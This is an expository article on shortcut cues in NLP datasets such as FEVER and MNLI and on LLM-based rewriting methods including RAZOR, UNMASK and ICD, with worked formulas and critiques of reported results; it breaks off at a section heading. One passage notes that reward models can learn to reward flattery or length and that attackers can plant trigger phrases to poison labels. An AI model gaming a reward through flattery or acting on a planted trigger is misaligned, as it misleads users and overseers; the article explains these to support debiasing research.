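# Rewriting Biased Training Data with Large Language Models: Methods, Results and Risks

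## Shortcut cues in training data and what a rewrite must preserve

Many language-processing systems are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign a label to new text, such as whether a claim is true or a review is favourable. The examples often contain patterns unrelated to the task. If most of the false claims in a data set contain the word "not", a classifier can score well by looking for "not" and ignoring the rest. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it is called a shortcut cue. One remedy is to have a large language model edit the examples, or write new ones, until the cue no longer predicts the label. That model is the rewriter, and the model, person or rule that decides whether to keep a rewrite is the checker.

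### Negation in fact checking

In fact verification, a model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The task's best-known data set is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered the claims, for instance by paraphrasing them, negating them or swapping one entity for another. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight altered claims that contained the word, hoping to discourage the habit.

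In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" in a fact-verification dataset were labelled "refutes", as were 90% of those containing "yet to". Only about a fifth of all training claims had that label. They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone. Without seeing any evidence, it chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. BERT may have relied partly on general knowledge rather than wording, but a simpler model without that knowledge, because its word representations started out random, still reached 54.1%.

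Testing on FEVER's own held-out examples cannot reveal the problem, because the same annotators wrote them in the same way. In the development set, 90% of claims containing "did not" are labeled "refutes", an even higher share than in training, so relying on the phrase improves a model's accuracy.

Schuster and colleagues therefore wrote a test set in which the claim's wording does not reveal the label. One original example pairs the claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. They added the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and invented evidence that he never went. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other, so across the four pairs "did not" appears equally often under both labels. On the newly written pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and that of NSMN, then the leading FEVER system, fell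 from 81.8% to 58.7%. Random guessing would score 50%. Faulty labels explain little of the fall, since two people who relabelled a sample agreed with 94% of the original labels.

A challenge test set is a test built so that relying on a known cue gives wrong answers. The failure it exposes can also occur in ordinary use. For example, the sentence "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019.

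### Inference, paraphrase and word overlap

Natural language inference resembles fact verification. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 pairs. Workers read photo captions and wrote three new sentences for each, one per label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Five genres were kept out of training so that a "mismatched" test set could measure performance on unfamiliar genres.

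Workers who write sentences from instructions fall into habits. The SNLI instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence entailed by a caption about two dogs in a field. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) later found "outdoors" and "animal" among the five words most indicative of entailment. Words such as "nobody" and "never" indicated contradiction, and long hypotheses tended to be neutral. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, about twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% on genres included in the training data and 52.3% on new ones. The cues persisted in new genres, presumably because workers wrote every hypothesis from similar instructions.

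Counterexamples are scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word among the 206,175 examples in one widely used version of the MNLI training set.

Word overlap between the two sentences is another cue. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fit that rule and 261 contradict it. Their challenge set, HANS, contains 30,000 template-built pairs. For half of them, the rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong label, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer" is followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors". Four models trained on MNLI labeled nearly all the pairs correctly when the rule gave the right label, but most scores were below 10% when it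 didn't, and BERT got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrase detection. It assembled 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some paraphrases and some not. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" share every word but differ in meaning. BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs, a large set of real user questions, scored over 90% on that data but 33% on PAWS pairs made from the same source, roughly what a model would get by answering "paraphrase" every time. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the score to 85% without lowering performance on the original test, so the model could learn to use word order when trained on examples where it mattered.

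In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measured all three gaps with the same BERT model and averaged the results over five training runs. Their figures give a baseline for judging any remedy. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS.

| Training data | Accuracy on its own validation set | Challenge test set | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | HANS | 62.0% |
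| Quora Question Pairs | 92.1% | PAWS | 44.3% |
| FEVER | 85.7% | FEVER Symmetric | 64.1% |

### Other cues, and how researchers find them

Large language models pick up some cues from the general text on which they first train, rather than from annotators' habits. One such cue is the popularity of named people and things. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models comparing two entities on a numerical property often rely on popularity even when they have learned the figures. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that this bias stayed strong across a 64-fold range of sizes in one model family, although larger models were more accurate. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), giving a job applicant the exact name of a public figure raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating of the applicant's leadership by 26%, although nothing in the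 accompanying note justified the increase.

Gender is a cue when, for example, most of the paralegals in a set of biographies are women. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested an extreme version by training six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals on data in which gender matched occupation 95% of the time, then reversing the match in the test data. They measured how often a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In one training set-up the models averaged 0.271, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Models trained on gender-balanced data reached 0.938.

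An author's style can also be a cue, if a clinician's phrasing goes with the diagnoses that clinician records most often. Length and tone can be cues in preference data, which consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these human choices to train a reward model, which then scores another model's answers. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or flattery. An attacker can also plant a cue by inserting a rare phrase, called a trigger, into examples that carry the label the attacker wants.

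Sometimes researchers know the cue in advance, from how the data came about. Otherwise they can count. Schuster and colleagues ranked phrases by local mutual information, which for a phrase w and a label l is

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front of it favours phrases that occur often. Gururangan and colleagues used the logarithm alone, with smoothing to keep rare words from dominating. Such counts find only words and short phrases. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) used automatically learned grammars to find more abstract patterns.

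*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to search for shortcut cues. The language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program keeps the patterns that predict a label beyond chance and tests them again on held-out examples. A trained model may not use these patterns, so a rewriter edits each one out of real examples, a checker confirms that the meaning has survived, and the program measures how far the trained model's confidence in the associated label drops.

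On MNLI, the method rediscovered word overlap, negation and hypothesis length without prompting. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the method found, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of ten with its label, but neither model used it. The editing step also helps separate shortcut cues from legitimate evidence. In film reviews, words of praise predict a positive label because they make the review positive, and the test rejected all 13 candidate patterns it could check.

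Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on preference pairs, where it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They had no reward model to test there, so those results establish only correlation. On a set of toxic comments, the patterns from this longer search gave better results than single-word statistics under one debiasing method (71.8% against 68.2% accuracy on the worst-served group) but worse results under another (66.0% against 69.3%). The search also misses anything that a line of code cannot express, including topic and most of what people mean by style.

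### Ways of rewriting

Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the examples that display a known cue backfires. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a cue for those labels instead. They recommend balancing the cue across labels, which requires adding text that the data set lacks.

A rewriter can replace an example, which keeps the data set the same size and removes the original wording. It can also keep the original and add a copy with one chosen feature changed, which is called counterfactual data augmentation. Either kind of edit can preserve the label or change it. A label-preserving rewrite changes the cue and should leave the correct label as it was, as when a biography of a male attorney becomes one of a female attorney. A label-changing rewrite uses a small edit to make a different label correct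 and leaves the rest of the text alone, so the same incidental words appear under both labels. A rewriter can also generate new examples from only a label and a description of what to write, with no original text to constrain the subject or style.

Two other kinds of remedy leave the text unchanged. Reweighting makes existing counterexamples count for more in training, while a debiasing loss, as in Meissner and colleagues' experiments, gives less weight to examples that a deliberately weak model already gets right by using the cue. Schuster and colleagues' reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on their new pairs only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and no form of weighting can add counterexamples that are missing from the data.

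Label-changing rewrites follow the example of an experiment with human editors. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that negative ones became positive and positive ones negative, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and 3 stars to 8. The workers could leave the word "horror" unchanged, although it had predicted a negative review. When the training data included both versions of the reviews, "horror" appeared under both labels and stopped predicting either.

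BERT trained on original and revised reviews is most fairly compared with BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all unedited. The model trained on both was slightly less accurate on original reviews (88.5% against 90.2%) but much more accurate on revised ones (95.1% against 86.1%). Part of that gain may come from learning the editors' habits. Amazon product reviews are better evidence because no editor had revised them, and accuracy on those rose from 80.0% to 85.1%. Later studies cast doubt on how far such gains extend.

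Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise inference pairs by rewriting the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed, and by rewriting the hypothesis while keeping the premise fixed. Rewriting the premise makes the same hypothesis appear with different labels. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs that included the revisions.

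### Three conditions for a perfect rewrite

Matton and colleagues specify exactly what an ideal label-preserving edit does. Their method edits texts at the moment of prediction rather than before training, but the requirements carry over:

- the cue takes the intended value;
- the content that determines the label stays as it was;
- the result is a text that could have occurred in the original data.

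If the cue does not take the intended value, the bias remains. How much remains is easy to calculate under one of Matton and colleagues' assumptions, that within each label the cue is independent of the relevant content. The cue then shifts a model's log-odds for label 1 over label 0 by a fixed amount,

λ(s) = log( P(cue = s | label 1) / P(cue = s | label 0) ),

which is zero when the cue is equally common under both labels. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) states the same goal in terms of information: the biased feature should add nothing to the prediction of the answer.

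Suppose a phrase occurs in 95% of refuted claims and 5% of supported ones. Its presence then multiplies the odds of "refuted" by 19. Adding a copy of every claim with the same label, but with the phrase removed if present and inserted if absent, brings both shares to 50% and the multiplier to 1. If one in five of these edits fails to change the phrase, the shares are 59% and 41% and the multiplier is about 1.4. Most of the bias is gone, but a model can still use the phrase to help predict the label.

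If a rewrite changes the label-relevant content, it creates label noise, meaning training examples with wrong labels. Negation makes this hard to avoid, because "not" is both the cue and part of the meaning. For example, FEVER's claim that Magic Johnson "did not play for the Lakers" is false. Deleting the negation makes the claim true, but it is still labeled "refutes". A sound rewrite would keep the claim false without using the phrase, for example by saying that he spent his whole career with other teams. These errors are concentrated among refuted claims without negation, which are the examples the rewriting was supposed to supply. A checker catches many but not all of them. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits that their checker had accepted, six no longer matched their labels.

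A rewrite can meet both requirements and still read unlike anything in the original data. Training on such text produces distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The usual source is off-target change, which is any change besides the intended one, such as a change in length, vocabulary or fluency. Even careful human editors leave signs of their work. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, BERT distinguished original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model leaves a machine trace, a recurring pattern of wording or style that marks a text as the model's. If the model has rewritten mainly examples with one label, its trace predicts that label and becomes a new shortcut cue.

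A label-changing rewrite reverses the first two requirements. It must change the label-relevant content enough to make the new label correct and leave the cue unchanged. The risks are editing so little that the old label remains correct, or so freely that other content changes too.

Cost strongly influenced whether people or models did the rewriting. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and $10,778 in total for a few thousand examples, and they still rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the inference data. Researchers then turned to smaller language models trained specifically to produce edits or whole examples. Those surveyed in *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) include a version of GPT-2 that wrote complete inference examples and CrossAug, which altered true claims and then their evidence. These models were cheap to run, but a new kind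 of edit could require retraining. Most also made only minimal changes, whereas *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) aimed for larger and more natural revisions. With large general-purpose models, researchers could specify an edit with just a written instruction. DISCO, published in 2023, used such a model to propose changed phrases and a second, task-specific model to filter them. RAZOR uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite claims without specifying the cue.

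## Fact checking with unknown cues: the RAZOR method

Balancing "did not" across labels requires knowing that it is a cue. RAZOR, Yang and colleagues' method, rewrites training text without that knowledge. The idea is to make the wording of texts so similar under every label that no surface feature, noticed or not, can serve as a shortcut cue. RAZOR scores each training text by how little it resembles texts with other labels. A language model then rewrites the highest-scoring texts, and the process repeats.

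### How RAZOR scores a text

The score combines how rare each word is with where it stands in the text. For rarity, Yang and colleagues use TF-IDF, a standard measure from document search. The weight of a word t in a text d is

S(t) = ( n(t, d) / |d| ) · log( |D| / D(t) ),

where n(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, |D| is the number of texts in the data set and D(t) is the number that contain t.

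In the refuted claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", each of the eight words occurs once, so the first factor is 1/8 for every word. If "not" occurs in one claim in ten and "Lakers" in one in 10,000, then with natural logarithms "not" has a weight of 0.29 and "Lakers" 1.15, four times as much.

RAZOR multiplies each weight by a positional encoding, a fixed list of λ numbers that depends only on the word's place in the text. For position p, entry k of the list is

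sin( p / 10000^(2k/λ) ) if k is even, and cos( p / 10000^(2k/λ) ) if k is odd.

The early entries change quickly from one position to the next, and the later ones hardly change. Yang and colleagues include position because a classifier may learn cues from a word's position as well as its frequency. Adding up the weighted lists and dividing by |d| − 1 gives a single vector, g(d), for the whole text. "Lakers" is the sixth word in "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" and the eighth in the negated version, so the two versions have different vectors.

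RAZOR compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The shortcut score is

γ(d) = 1 − the mean of cos( g(d), g(d′) ) over all texts d′ with a different label.

For the Magic Johnson claim, the mean covers every supported claim in the data, whatever its subject. A high score means the claim's pattern of rare and common words is unusual among supported claims.

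### The rewriting loop

Each round has five steps:

1. RAZOR scores all the texts and selects the k highest scorers, because rewriting everything would cost too much.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo receives each selected claim, its label and an instruction to write new claims that keep the label. The evidence stays the same. Some randomness in the sampling makes the candidates differ from one another.
3. A second session of GPT-3.5-Turbo receives the evidence and a candidate, and judges whether the evidence supports or refutes it. RAZOR discards candidates whose label has changed.
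4. RAZOR scores the remaining candidates. The one with the lowest score replaces the original claim, so the data set stays the same size.
5. The loop starts again, and ends when the total cosine similarity between texts with different labels has reached its maximum.

Suppose the evidence for the Magic Johnson claim is that he played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. The rewriter might produce these candidates:

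| Candidate | Correct label | Contains a negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers. | Refutes | Yes |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supports | No |
| Magic Johnson spent his whole career with the Celtics. | Refutes | No |

The checker should reject the claim that he played for the Lakers. The Celtics claim is the useful one, but it may not get the better score. The vector records only how rare the words are and where they stand, so replacing "not" with another word that occurs in equally many claims would leave it unchanged. A negating word affects the score only through its frequency and by shifting the positions of later words, so the claim with "never" could easily get the better score.

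The checker can repeat the rewriter's mistakes because, although it runs in a separate session without access to the rewriter's conversation, it is the same model with the same knowledge and gaps. For example, the candidate "Magic Johnson grew up in Boston" is false, because he grew up in Michigan, but evidence about his years with the Lakers does not refute it. A model that knows Johnson's biography could still offer the claim as refuted by that evidence, and a second session of the same model could accept the label. A different model might be less likely to repeat the mistake, though any checker lets some wrong labels through. Yang and colleagues also ran RAZOR with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, but they changed the rewriter and the checker together, so the results do not show how much using a different model as the checker would help.

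### Balance and uniformity

The score compares a text only with texts that have other labels. A claim with an unusual pattern therefore scores high even if the pattern is just as unusual among claims with the same label and so does not help predict the label. RAZOR may use many of its rewrites on such claims.

A related problem is that the stopping rule favours uniform text over text that is merely balanced across labels. Suppose half the supported claims and half the refuted claims have one pattern, the other halves have another, and the cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0.5. The pattern is useless for predicting the label, so nothing needs fixing. Yet the average similarity across labels is only 0.75, and RAZOR could raise it to 1 by giving every claim the same pattern. A classifier trained on such uniform text may perform poorly on real claims, which are more varied.

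Equalising surface features can also erase words that carry meaning. This risk is smaller in fact checking, where the label depends on how the claim relates to the evidence and no word in the claim should determine it. But Yang and colleagues set out their theory for tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable, where making words of praise equally common under both labels would remove what the classifier is supposed to learn. The label check limits the damage, because a favourable review must remain favourable, but the praise may become vaguer or more unusual.

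### A definition that requires an error

Yang and colleagues also define a shortcut formally. A set of words in a text is a shortcut if

- the classifier gives the same answer from those words alone as from the whole text;
- that answer is wrong; and
- the set contains no more words than the rest of the text.

Counting a cue as a shortcut only when the classifier answers wrongly excludes the examples that teach the classifier the cue. A classifier that answers "refutes" just because the Magic Johnson claim contains "did not" is right, so the phrase is not a shortcut under this definition. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) pairs the same claim with invented evidence that Johnson played for the Giants and no other team. The evidence now supports the claim but the classifier still answers "refutes", so "did not" counts as a shortcut, even though the classifier relied on the phrase in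 the same way both times.

The definition affects how Yang and colleagues interpret their results. They expect removing shortcuts to raise accuracy even on FEVER's ordinary test set, which would follow if shortcuts always caused errors. But the negation cue helps on that test set, so a classifier that stops using it could lose accuracy there, and a gain is weak evidence that the cue is gone. Yang and colleagues make a similar point when they discount a rival method's high score on the ordinary test set because that set contains shortcuts.

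They use the definition to derive a lemma that shortcut words receive, on average, at least as much of the classifier's attention as other words. Attention is how such models weight the words they process. The proof compares upper bounds on the attention each group receives, but upper bounds cannot establish which total is larger. RAZOR never uses the classifier or its attention weights, so the algorithm does not depend on the lemma, and the lemma offers little support for RAZOR's score.

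### Results on FEVER

Yang and colleagues rewrote only the training data and left the test sets alone. They compared RAZOR with five other methods:

- EDA makes random changes such as swapping words or inserting synonyms.
- CrossAug adds altered claims and altered evidence.
- Reweighting is the method of Schuster and colleagues.
- Product of Experts is a debiasing loss in which the weak model receives only the claim.
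- CLEVER also trains a claim-only model, but subtracts its output when making predictions.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported spread. "Adversarial" is a separate set of claims written to make fact-checking systems fail.

| Training method | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.93 ± 0.51 | 64.10 ± 1.21 | 90.05 ± 0.48 | 66.99 ± 1.30 |
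| EDA | 87.99 ± 0.30 | 65.20 ± 0.99 | 89.25 ± 0.32 | 66.35 ± 1.54 |
| CrossAug | 90.28 ± 0.42 | 63.58 ± 1.20 | 91.00 ± 0.46 | 67.02 ± 1.44 |
| Reweighting | 87.50 ± 0.88 | 64.52 ± 2.21 | 89.09 ± 1.21 | 67.23 ± 2.03 |
| Product of Experts | 86.25 ± 1.78 | 65.20 ± 2.76 | 90.20 ± 1.78 | 68.00 ± 2.49 |
| CLEVER | 85.13 ± 1.20 | 56.16 ± 2.54 | 86.55 ± 1.72 | 62.63 ± 2.96 |
| RAZOR with LLaMA | 87.97 ± 1.20 | 66.03 ± 1.95 | 90.59 ± 2.32 | 68.77 ± 3.01 |
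| RAZOR with GPT-3.5 | 88.73 ± 2.23 | 66.66 ± 1.98 | 90.45 ± 1.99 | 69.21 ± 1.64 |

On the adversarial set, both classifiers reach their highest accuracy with RAZOR using GPT-3.5, which beats training on the original data by 2.56 points for BERT and 2.22 points for RoBERTa. The F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, rises from 69.81 to 73.78 for BERT and from 73.13 to 76.08 for RoBERTa.

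These gains are not much larger than the spread. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, BERT's gain in accuracy is about two and a half standard errors, fairly good evidence of a real difference. If there were only three runs, it would be just under two standard errors. RAZOR's lead over Product of Experts is about one standard error even with five runs, which is too little to rank the methods. On the ordinary test set, RAZOR's gain for BERT is only 0.80 points, with a spread of more than 2.

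The adversarial set is also a poor test of whether a model relies on negation. Yang and colleagues link to the FEVER 2.0 data, which came from a 2019 competition. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams wrote claims to defeat existing systems by whatever means worked. One team changed dates, such as "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and combined facts from linked Wikipedia articles. Another wrote claims that required reasoning about the size of geographic regions, and a third generated claims with a version of GPT-2.

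This test set was not designed to break the link between negation and "refutes", although Yang and colleagues describe it as free of shortcuts. A classifier could score higher on it by handling dates or unfamiliar wording better, while relying on "not" as much as before. The set is also small. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* lists 1,174 claims, so 2.56% is about 30 claims.

Yang and colleagues do not report results on the symmetric test set of Schuster and colleagues. In that set, a claim's wording does not reveal its label, so it would have measured reliance on the cue more directly.

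### CrossAug and the value of plain paraphrasing

Unlike RAZOR, CrossAug changes the evidence. It starts with a claim that the evidence supports, such as that the film *Little Miss Sunshine* took over 30 days to shoot. BART, a language model that Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of true and false claims, changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days", so the original evidence refutes the new claim. A program then makes the same substitution in the evidence, which produces new evidence that supports the new claim and refutes the old one.

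Both claims now appear once under each label, as in the symmetric test set. The program doesn't edit the evidence if more than three words of the claim have changed, because longer substitutions often produce nonsense. In all, the method adds about 58 examples for every 100 originals.

Lee and colleagues' own results for CrossAug are the opposite of those in Yang and colleagues' table. In Lee and colleagues' tests, CrossAug lowered BERT's average accuracy over five runs from 86.15% to 85.34% on ordinary FEVER and raised it from 49.66% to 51.78% on the adversarial set. Yang and colleagues found a gain of 2.35 points on the ordinary set and a loss of 0.52 points on the adversarial one. The starting accuracies on the adversarial set also differ widely (49.66% against 64.10%), probably because Lee and colleagues kept all three FEVER labels while Yang and colleagues describe a choice between two.

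Yang and colleagues suggest that CrossAug's negated claims introduce new shortcuts. This is plausible because when CrossAug skips the change to the evidence, it keeps the new claim only under "refutes". But when Lee and colleagues trained a model on the new claims without the new evidence, its accuracy still rose on both the adversarial set (to 51.96%) and the symmetric set (from 58.77% to 61.00%). Adding only the new evidence brought the symmetric score to 67.06%, and the full method reached 68.90%. Most of the gain on the symmetric set evidently came from seeing the same claim with different evidence, and RAZOR supplies no such pairs.

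Other methods also fare worse in Yang and colleagues' comparison than elsewhere. CLEVER comes last in all four columns of their table, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, reports that it beat CrossAug and versions of Product of Experts by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that Product of Experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 9.8 points, while in Yang and colleagues' experiment it gained 1.1 points on the adversarial set. These figures don't contradict one another, since the test sets differ, but they show how much a method's rank depends on the test.

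Lee and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment makes RAZOR's gain harder to interpret. They used GPT-2 to paraphrase every claim and added the paraphrases with their labels unchanged, without scoring the claims or trying to remove cues. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the adversarial set, slightly more than RAZOR's 2.56, but by only 0.25 points on the symmetric set, far less than the spread between runs. So paraphrasing alone can produce a gain of RAZOR's size on the adversarial set while leaving the reliance on negation almost unchanged. The two set-ups differ in their labels and in whether the original claims remain, so the similar gains do not prove that they have the same cause. But paraphrasing alone is a simpler explanation for RAZOR's gain, and the adversarial results cannot rule it out.

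### Natural language inference

Yang and colleagues had no adversarial set for inference, so they trained on one corpus and tested on another. The largest gain came when BERT trained on SNLI and faced MNLI. They report increases of 5.63 points in accuracy and 8.14 points in F1, but these are relative percentages. The true differences are smaller:

| BERT trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI | Original data | RAZOR with GPT-3.5 | Difference in points | Relative change |
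|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.15 ± 2.89 | 74.10 ± 3.20 | 3.95 | 5.63% |
| F1 | 62.75 ± 2.77 | 67.86 ± 3.57 | 5.11 | 8.14% |

With LLaMA as rewriter and checker, BERT's results were about the same, at 74.25% accuracy and an F1 of 68.73. RoBERTa gained less, from 85.35% to 86.50% accuracy with GPT-3.5. In the other direction, from MNLI to SNLI, BERT rose from 83.05% to 84.75% and RoBERTa from 90.30% to 91.45%. These gains are small compared with a spread of one to three points, although results improved in every case.

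BERT trained on SNLI scores 91.65% on SNLI's own test set, over 20 points more than on MNLI. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that SNLI contains more shortcuts, but it may just reflect the change from photo captions to MNLI's wider range of genres. Swapping the test sets also does not remove the known cues, since negation is associated with contradiction in both corpora. A classifier could improve on the swapped test while still relying on negation.

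Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models gain less from RAZOR because they are less prone to shortcuts, which would make it most useful for small classifiers. BERT gained more than RoBERTa on inference, which fits this explanation, but the two gained almost equally on FEVER's adversarial set. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* reports that RAZOR failed to help two larger models on paraphrase data.

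### Whether the cue or the rewriter explains the gain

To test whether RAZOR had removed a known cue, Yang and colleagues counted "no" and "not" in 500 pairs of original and rewritten FEVER claims. The rewrites contained 36.2% fewer of these words, although nobody had told the rewriter about negation. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction by a factor of two, but the factor is about 1.6.

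A cue can become less common without becoming weaker. Suppose "not" occurs in 20% of refuted claims and 2% of supported ones, and both figures fall by 36.2%, to 12.8% and 1.3%. The word is still ten times as common among refuted claims, so it predicts the label as well as before in the claims that contain it. The cue weakens only if its frequency falls by a larger percentage among refuted claims than among supported ones, which a total count cannot show.

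Yang and colleagues also compared the wording of the training and test sets using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. After rewriting, the training data's BLEU score against the adversarial set rose from 11.02 to 22.41, while its score against the ordinary test set fell slightly, from 13.33 to 12.02. They interpret this as a reduction in surface bias. But the figures also mean that the rewritten training text resembled the adversarial claims more closely, and a language model had written some of those claims. Classifiers usually do better on text that resembles their training data, whether or not a cue has been removed.

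In a small survey, ten people judged explanations of the classifier's decisions on ten pieces of evidence. Each explanation used colour to highlight the words that pushed RoBERTa towards "supports" or "refutes". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the reasonableness of the explanations at 2.50 on average for the original model and 4.14 for the one trained with RAZOR, and they preferred the RAZOR explanation 79% of the time. However, the original model was shown with the original claim and the RAZOR model with a rewritten one, so people may have preferred the RAZOR explanations partly because the new claims were easier to match to the evidence.

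RAZOR's gains might come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, since text from a strong language model could be better training material however the claims to rewrite were chosen. Yang and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They kept GPT-3.5-Turbo and the rest of the loop, but replaced the vectors built from TF-IDF and position with the model's own token embeddings, learned vectors that mix a word's meaning with its surface form. On FEVER's ordinary test set, RAZOR outperformed both this version and training on the original data, with BERT and with RoBERTa. In the same comparison on the adversarial set, with classifiers trained on only 500 examples, RAZOR improved accuracy and F1 by two to four points. Since both versions used the same rewriter, Yang and colleagues conclude that the framework as a whole, and not GPT alone,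 drives the improvement.

The ablation shows that the choice of claims and rewrites matters, but not that RAZOR's score makes a good choice. The embedding version may make a bad one, and Yang and colleagues suggest that embeddings could blur the boundary between the classes. A more informative control would rewrite the same number of randomly chosen claims and keep a random candidate that passed the label check. If this control worked as well as RAZOR, the benefit would come from paraphrasing. If RAZOR did better, including on the symmetric test set, there would be good reason to think that its score can find cues nobody has named.

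## Instruction-tuning data: rewriting until cue and answer are independent

RAZOR pushes texts with different labels towards similar wording, but it does not measure whether a particular cue still predicts the label. ICD, the method Sun and colleagues introduce in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, measures how much a cue reveals about the answer and rewrites training examples to bring that amount to zero. The paper applies ICD to instruction tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns from written instructions paired with the answers it should give. For example, an instruction might present a premise and a hypothesis and ask whether the first entails the second.

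### Information gain as a target

Entropy measures uncertainty about the answer. If answer y has probability P(y), the entropy in bits is

H(Y) = − Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y).

Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a certain answer gives 0. The uncertainty that remains after learning the value of a cue B is the average entropy within each cue value:

H(Y | B) = Σ P(b) · H(Y | B = b).

Information gain is the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | B).

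Take 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, with a negation in 100 of the positive reviews and 300 of the negative ones.

| | Positive | Negative | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 100 | 300 | 0.81 bits |
| Without a negation | 400 | 200 | 0.92 bits |

The label's entropy is 1 bit before checking for a negation and averages 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.88 bits, afterwards, so the information gain is about 0.12 bits. If a rewriter adds a negation to 200 positive reviews while keeping them positive, negations occur in 300 positive and 300 negative reviews. The reviews with and without negations are then each half positive and half negative, so the information gain is zero.

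The general condition follows from another way of writing the gain:

Σ P(b, y) · log₂( P(y | b) / P(y) ).

Each term is the local mutual information that Schuster and colleagues used to rank phrases, here summed over all cue values and answers. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when P(y | b) = P(y) for every b and y, meaning that cue and answer are independent. If the answers are equally common overall, independence means that they are also equally common for each cue value, which is ICD's target.

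This goal is older than ICD. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argued in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. They also showed why collecting more data does not help. If annotators habitually pair a word with one label and discard half of the examples that break the habit, the word will have that label two-thirds of the time, however many examples they write. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applied the same standard to words, word pairs, sentence length and word overlap. ICD adds a way to meet the standard for a chosen cue with few edits.

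### Finding the cue

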